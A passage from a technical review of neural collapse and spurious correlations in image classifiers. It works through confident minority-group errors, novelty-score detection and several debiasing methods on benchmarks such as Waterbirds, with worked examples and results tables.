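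They also construct an example in which a rare subclass falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary without reaching the wrong class's mean. The majority of one class lies near (4, 4) and the majority of the other near (−4, −4). A rare subclass of the first class lies near (−4, 2). As this subclass becomes rarer, the class means approach the majorities, and the decision boundary becomes the line halfway between them. The rare subclass is then 6.0 from the wrong mean and 8.2 from the right one. The classifier gets almost all of it wrong, even though its distance from the wrong mean is more than half the distance between the two means (11.3).

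### How confident is an error at a given distance?

Whether such errors are confident depends on the position along the line between the two means. If μ_r is the mean of the right class and μ_w that of the wrong one, the position of a feature vector h is

t = (h − μ_w)·(μ_r − μ_w) / ‖μ_r − μ_w‖².

The quantity t is 0 at the wrong mean, ½ at the midpoint and 1 at the right mean. In the memorisation example, t for a new minority image equals c, the share of the bird signal.

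Suppose that the classifier's weights point along this line and that, at each mean, the score of that class exceeds the other by G. The lead of the wrong label then falls evenly from G at t = 0 to −G at t = 1, and the probability of the wrong label is

σ(G(1 − 2t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Position t | G = 4 | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the wrong mean) | 0.98 | 0.99995 | Over 0.9999 |
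| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.9997 | Over 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

With G = 10, the classifier still assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.98 when an image has moved 30% of the way from the wrong mean to the right one, so high confidence does not show that an image is close to the wrong mean. If errors were spread evenly between the wrong mean and the midpoint, 78% would have confidence above 0.9, but only 20% would lie within the first tenth of the distance between the means.

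Moving at right angles to the line does not change the confidence. The rare subclass in Sohoni and colleagues' example has t = 0.375, so with G = 10 the classifier would assign a probability of 0.92 to the wrong label. Part of the subclass's distance from the wrong mean is at right angles to the line and does not affect this probability.

Under these assumptions, however, a low-confidence error cannot be close to the wrong mean, because an image close to that mean would get a confident wrong label. With G = 10, a confidence below 0.9 means that t is at least 0.39.

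Longer training in the terminal phase can also make errors more confident by increasing the classifier's scores, without moving any features. With two labels, the training loss at a class mean is log(1 + e⁻ᴳ), where G is the gap between the labels' scores, so a loss of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a G of about 11.5. Doubling the classifier's weights doubles G, which raises a confidence of 0.73 at t = 0.45 to 0.88.

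### What the benchmark results can tell us

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, Sohoni and colleagues, and You and colleagues report accuracies as their main results. These results do not include the distances from misclassified minority images to the two class means, or the confidence of those errors.

Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with retrained classifiers and grey backgrounds narrow the range a little, because they show that the features of most new images still contain a usable bird signal. In the simplified model, a grey background contributes nothing, so a waterbird gets the right label whenever c is above zero, but on a land background it gets the wrong label whenever c is below ½. The results fit a bird signal that is present but too weak to outweigh a land background, with errors anywhere between the wrong mean and the midpoint.

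The closest thing to a prediction about confidence comes from LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, where an idealised network assigns the shortcut's label a theoretical probability of about 0.95.

For each misclassified minority test image, researchers could report t, the distance from the line between the means, and the probability of the predicted label, using only the last-layer features and the classifier. Comparing these values with those of majority errors would show whether minority errors are unusually confident or whether the network is overconfident in general.

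### When would a novelty score flag the error?

A novelty score is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, including those that get a confident label. Many such scores use the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, build on the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k),

where Σ is the within-class covariance of the training features. It counts a displacement as large if the training features vary little in that direction. The detector flags an image when its smallest d_k exceeds a threshold, which users typically set so that 95% of ordinary validation images pass.

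Suppose the class means are at +5 and −5 on a line, G = 10, and validation features have a standard deviation of 1 or 2 around their means. The threshold then corresponds to a distance from the nearest mean of about 2.0 if the standard deviation is 1, or about 3.9 if it is 2.

| Position t | Distance from wrong mean | Confidence in wrong label | Flagged if the spread is 1? | Flagged if the spread is 2? |
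|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9997 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.73 | Yes | Yes |

The score does not detect errors near the wrong mean, which are also the most confident errors. It can detect a confident error at t = 0.3, but only if ordinary test features are tightly concentrated. Sideways displacement makes detection more likely because it increases the distance from both means without reducing confidence.

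Kim and Yoon add a second term, the variance of the distances d_k across classes. They found that ordinary images are usually close to one class mean and far from the others, which gives a high variance, while images from unrelated datasets are far from all the means. With two labels, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two distances. In the example, that difference is proportional to 1 − 2t, which already determines the confidence. The extra term would therefore make a confident minority error look more ordinary.

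Their theory does not cover such errors either, because it assumes that every ordinary image, including new ones, is closer to its own class mean than to any other. A minority image near the wrong class mean violates this assumption. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in their experiments, with images from other datasets as the novel inputs, so they did not test rare groups within a class.

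The choice of validation images also affects whether the score can detect a minority group. In the Waterbirds validation set, about half of the images of each kind of bird show the unusual background. A threshold that passes 95% of the validation images can therefore flag at most about 10% of this minority, however far their features lie from both means. A threshold set on images with the training proportions could flag more of them, but it would still miss those whose features lie close to the wrong mean.

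## Does it help to keep subgroups apart, or to merge them more fully?

If collapse within a class causes errors on minority groups, merging the groups more fully should increase those errors, and keeping them apart should reduce them. Researchers have tried both. Contrary to this prediction, they report large gains in minority-group accuracy from several methods that draw on neural collapse and aim to merge the groups. But these methods change several things at once, and where researchers tested the parts separately, merging accounted for less than half of the gain, and sometimes very little of it.

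### Two gaps between groups

The effect of merging subgroups depends on which difference between the images it removes. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for worst-group error, which for Waterbirds depends on two gaps between the groups' average features. The bird gap, c, separates waterbirds from landbirds on the same background, and the background gap, s, separates birds of the same kind on different backgrounds. Both gaps are measured along the direction the classifier uses, in units of the standard deviation within a group.

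With the decision boundary in the middle, the average of each majority group lies (c + s)/2 on the correct side of it, and that of each minority group (c − s)/2. For normally distributed features, the error rate of the minority groups is Φ((s − c)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Situation | Bird gap c | Background gap s | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 2 | 16% |
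| Background gap disappears | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Bird gap shrinks by half | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Spread within groups shrinks by half | 8 | 4 | 2% |

Closing the background gap merges the two groups in each class, which helps because the background was misleading. Shrinking the bird gap hurts because the bird is the true cue. Tightening each group around its own average makes both gaps larger relative to the spread, so it helps the minority only if the bird gap is larger than the background gap. With a bird gap of c = 2 and a background gap of s = 4, halving the spread would raise the minority error from 84% to 98%.

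These gaps concern new images, since memorisation can close the background gap on the training set alone.

### Penalising the background gap

Park and colleagues turn the formula into a training method. They start from a loss that concentrates on the worst group, then add a penalty on the background gap and a reward for a large bird gap. Their method requires a group label for every training example. A separate method can infer these labels, and on a coloured version of MNIST they matched the true groups in over 95% of cases.

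| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

The ERM and group DRO figures come from an earlier benchmark study, so differences in training set-up may contribute to the gains. An ablation on coloured MNIST, where colour matched the label in 95% of the training images, gives a cleaner comparison. Worst-group accuracy was 10.1% with ERM, 70.7% with the worst-group loss alone, 71.6% when a penalty on the background gap was added without the bird reward, and 72.8% with the full method. The loss therefore accounted for about 97% of the improvement.

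The regulariser may matter more when minority examples are extremely rare. With a 99% correlation, group DRO reached 38.7% and the full method 56.0%. When Park and colleagues removed one minority group from the training set, group DRO reached 44.1% and the full method 59.6%. Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples, but a penalty on the effect of colour in one class might carry over to the other class.

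The penalty does not force the groups to merge completely. Park and colleagues define it as the correlation between the classifier vectors and the background gap, multiplied by the size of the gap. The size cancels, leaving only the part of the gap that lies along the classifier vectors. Two groups could stay far apart at right angles to those vectors without increasing the penalty.

The printed formula also has a problem when there are only two labels. It averages the correlation over the labels, so the terms cancel if the two classifier vectors point in opposite directions. Either the code handles two-label datasets differently, or the regulariser has little effect on them.

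### ETF-Debias: a ready-made shortcut

Wang and colleagues take a less direct approach with ETF-Debias, which supplies the spurious attribute to the classifier during training so that the network is less likely to learn it from the images.

1. Before training, they create one fixed vector for each value of the attribute, such as each kind of image damage. The vectors form a simplex ETF.
2. During training, they look up the attribute of each image and attach the matching vector to the features that the network computes. The classifier predicts the label from both parts.
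3. An extra loss term trains the classifier to predict the attribute from the fixed vector alone, which strengthens its reliance on that vector.
4. At test time, they replace the fixed vector with zeros, so only the learned features affect the prediction.

A two-label example shows why this could work. Suppose that 95% of images have the usual attribute, and that the fixed vector raises the score of the attribute's usual label above the other label's by a = log 19 ≈ 2.94. Before the model has learned anything from the images, it then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on majority images and 0.05 on minority images. In a set of 100 images, the majority contributes 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 to the gradient, and the minority contributes the same amount, 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. A learned feature that repeated the attribute would help one group as much as it hurt the other, so the gradient would not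 push the model to learn it, whereas a feature that captured the true cue would help both groups.

The XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar reaches the same balance, but there the network stores the shortcut in its own weights, while ETF-Debias, by Wang and colleagues, stores it in a removable part.

The extra loss term slightly overshoots this balance. At its usual strength of 0.8, the lead in the example settles at 3.56 instead of 2.94, so training weakly favors features that encode the attribute in reverse.

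ETF-Debias needs the attribute of every training image. The table gives test accuracy on three datasets whose test sets contain only minority examples. Biased FFHQ contains face photographs, with age as the label and gender as the attribute. BAR shows people performing actions such as climbing, with the place as the attribute.

| Dataset | Minority share in training | Ordinary training | Best of six earlier methods | ETF-Debias |
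|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased FFHQ | 0.5% | 53.3% | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Biased FFHQ | 5% | 78.9% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Dogs & Cats | 1% | 52.0% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 5% | 76.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| BAR | 1% | 68.0% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| BAR | 5% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 83.7% |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% minority examples, overall test accuracy rose from 39.5% to 65.3%. The collapse measures also fell further than under ordinary training, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this greater collapse of the features contributes to the better generalisation.

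In theory, though, ETF-Debias should not merge the groups completely. The unconstrained feature model predicts merging because the optimization problem is the same for all examples with the same label. The fixed vector breaks this symmetry by pushing majority examples toward the correct label and minority examples toward the wrong one, which the minority's learned features have to offset. In the earlier two-label example, both groups settled 1.63 from the decision boundary. If the fixed vector adds 1 to the majority's lead and subtracts 1 from the minority's, the majority settles at 1.10 and the minority at 2.24. The full vector that the classifier receives cannot collapse to one point per class, because its fixed part differs between groups.

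The lower collapse measures may therefore be a by-product of learning the right cue. A network that recognises the object places majority and minority images close together, whether or not the closeness itself is useful.

In two ablations, ETF-Debias still worked well without the extra loss term, but its accuracy dropped sharply when random vectors replaced the simplex ETF. The drop is surprising if only the angles matter, because random unit vectors in 64 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and so are ten ETF vectors, whose pairwise cosine is −0.11. The scale of the random vectors might explain part of the drop. Neither ablation varies how far the groups merge while keeping everything else the same.

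### Pulling every environment to the same targets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to remove the spurious part of the input, then merge what remains. They divide the training data into environments that differ in how the spurious attribute relates to the label. They multiply each input x by a learned mask m, so that m ⊙ x should contain the object and (1 − m) ⊙ x the background. The classifier is a fixed simplex ETF, and the loss pulls the masked images of each class to the same ETF vector in every environment. They then train a new network to classify the masked inputs.

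The method can also work without environment labels. It trains a separate model on the background part of each environment's images, then moves each image to the environment whose model gives the image's label the highest probability. It repeats these steps until few images move.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compare their fixed targets with two other ways of training the mask, IRM and REx. Both also encourage predictions that hold across environments, but they do so by penalizing gradients (IRM) or differences in loss (REx). The table gives average accuracy in a new environment when the environment labels are known.

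| Dataset | ERM | Mask with REx | Mask with IRM | Mask with fixed ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5% | 61.3% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| ColoredCOCO | 45.4% | 56.0% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| COCOPlaces | 20.1% | 27.4% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

All three methods use a mask, so this comparison tests collapse more directly than most ablations do. The fixed ETF improves on the better of the other two methods by only 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points, while its gain over ERM is 12.6 to 14.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from masking and using several environments. The figures are averages, not worst-group accuracies, but the ColoredMNIST result still reflects performance on minority images, because the usual link between colour and label is reversed in 90% of the test set. On NICO, a set of real photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 85.4%, or to 85.9%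 with inferred environments.

### Moving the minority to the majority's mean

Lu, Chai and Wang (2024), in *Neural Collapse-Inspired Debiased Representation Learning for Min-Max Fairness*, first used ordinary training to fit a ResNet-50 to every training image in Waterbirds, then computed each group's average features on the test set. The spread within each group fell during training, but the averages of the majority and minority groups of the same class stayed misaligned. The cosine between the waterbird and landbird averages was also higher for the two minority groups than for the two majority groups. The same pattern appeared on two face datasets, CelebA and UTK.

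This is more direct evidence about test features than accuracy is. It suggests that new images form separate groups within each class, with the minority groups of opposite classes closer together, as one would expect if the background shifts features along the same direction as the bird, leaving a minority distance of (c − s)/2. The cosine doesn't show whether the minority averages are on the right side of the boundary, because it would be the same if they had swapped places.

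Lu and colleagues conclude that the features are the weak point rather than the classifier, because the cosine between the two classifier vectors approaches −1 while the cosine between the class averages stays far above it. Both observations have simpler explanations. Two classifier vectors trained with cross-entropy end up pointing in opposite directions almost automatically. The features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so the cosine between two class averages cannot fall below zero unless the global mean is subtracted first, which their formula does not do. Last-layer retraining also works well on Waterbirds, which counts against their conclusion.

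As a remedy, they freeze each classifier vector in the direction of the average features of its class's majority group. They then train the rest of the network with two losses that use group labels, one of which aligns the group averages. On image, text and tabular data, they report better results for the worst-performing groups than earlier methods achieved.

In the unconstrained feature model, all examples of a class already share one optimum for any fixed classifier, so freezing the classifier changes where groups merge but would not by itself make them merge more. The average of the majority waterbirds contains a water signal, so the target is partly spurious. A network could also reach this target in training just by memorising the 56 waterbirds on land.

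Collapse and fairness are also associated in debiased language models. In a model that predicts the next word, each possible word acts as a class. After debiasing, the output vectors align more closely with the class means than in biased models. This alignment of the classifier is NC3. The finding does not show that representations of texts about different groups of people have merged, or that closer alignment caused the reduction in bias.

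### Keeping structure inside the class

The opposite approach allows a class to have several parts, but giving the class several targets is not enough to keep those parts separate. *Neural Collapse To Multiple Centers For Imbalanced Data* (2024) assigns several centres to each class in a fixed classifier, but proves that under its loss the features of a class still tend to collapse to a single point, the average of those centres. Extra centres do not separate subgroups if the loss does not distinguish between them. The experiments tested rare classes rather than rare groups within a class, and the method performed about as well as classical remedies for imbalance.

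Hong, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Harmonizing Implicit Subpopulations* that forcing very different subpopulations to identical features can impair generalisation. In their toy example, one coordinate predicts the label better in a common subpopulation, and another predicts it better in a rare one. ERM relies on the first coordinate and does badly on the rare subpopulation. The difference between the subpopulations is useful here because it determines which coordinate to use. Merging them by ignoring the second coordinate would remove a true cue, unlike merging waterbirds by ignoring the background, which removes a misleading one.

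Their method, SHE (Scatter and Harmonize), discovers subpopulations without labels for them.

1. The network has a separate set of outputs for each possible subpopulation, and the method learns the probability that each training example belongs to each one.
2. The loss rewards a division that makes the labels easier to predict from the images. It subtracts the uncertainty about the label that remains once the subpopulation is known, so simply sorting the examples by label brings no benefit.
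3. Another term keeps the outputs for different subpopulations from becoming the same.
4. For a new image, the method combines the scores z_s of each label as log Σ_s exp(z_s), which gives every subpopulation equal weight.

On photographs from the COCO dataset, SHE separated whole apples and bananas from cut-up ones and improved accuracy on rare subpopulations. Hong and colleagues also show that features vary much less within the subpopulations it finds than within whole classes under ERM. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since dividing a class can only reduce the average variance within its parts.

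Hong and colleagues treat spurious correlation as a separate problem, but a small calculation suggests how their method, SHE, might behave on it. Suppose that SHE divides the Waterbirds images into those with the usual background and those with the unusual one. Let the bird contribute u to the correct label's lead and the background contribute a, so that the lead is u + a in one set of outputs and u − a in the other. If the two labels have opposite scores, the combined lead is u. The background's contribution cancels even though the features still encode the background. However, the background alone predicts the label perfectly within each part, so the network might never learn the bird signal u.

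The contrastive losses that prevent class collapse also preserve variation, but most of the evidence described earlier for these losses is about recognising subclasses rather than worst-group accuracy.

### What a gain in minority accuracy proves

Higher minority accuracy means that new minority images fall on the correct side of the boundary more often, but it doesn't show that merging their training features was the reason. Last-layer retraining, which leaves the network's features fixed, did slightly better on the worst group in Waterbirds than the regulariser of Park and colleagues. A large gain is therefore possible without merging or separating the subgroups' features.

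The results are stronger evidence against the simple form of the collapse hypothesis. If merging groups of the same class were harmful in itself, methods designed to merge them should not keep improving minority accuracy. Merging could still do some harm that is outweighed by the benefit of suppressing the spurious attribute.

Varying training length, weight decay or early stopping does not isolate the effect of collapse, because each also changes what the network has learned. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM on Waterbirds after one epoch, worst-group accuracy was far lower than after full training. The early model had less time to collapse, but it had also failed to learn most of the minority training images. The fall in worst-group accuracy during long class-balanced training on CelebA is also ambiguous, because memorisation and collapse can both increase over time. Wang and colleagues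 tracked collapse in ordinary training for 500 epochs but compared the accuracy of different methods after 200, so their experiments do not settle the matter either.

Weight decay has two effects that are hard to separate. In the unconstrained feature model, a stronger penalty makes the training features of different groups merge faster. In a real network, it also discourages memorising individual images, which could lead the network to rely on the true cue. If minority accuracy improves under stronger weight decay, the reduced memorisation could be responsible even if the faster merging did harm.

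Researchers can also induce collapse through the architecture. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) does this to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It places two frozen layers with simplex ETF weights between the network and its classifier, and scales their output to a fixed length. Training networks on Waterbirds with and without these layers would vary collapse more directly than changing the training length, although the layers might also affect which features the network learns.

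A cleaner experiment would start from one network that already fits every training image. Researchers could continue training copies of it with different penalties on the last-layer features, then compare the copies at the same training loss. For each copy, they would measure the distance between the training groups of each class, and the bird and background gaps on test images. If collapse harms the minority, the bird gap should shrink relative to the background gap as the training groups merge. If the ratio of the two gaps stays the same while the distance between the training groups falls a hundredfold, collapse does not cause the errors.
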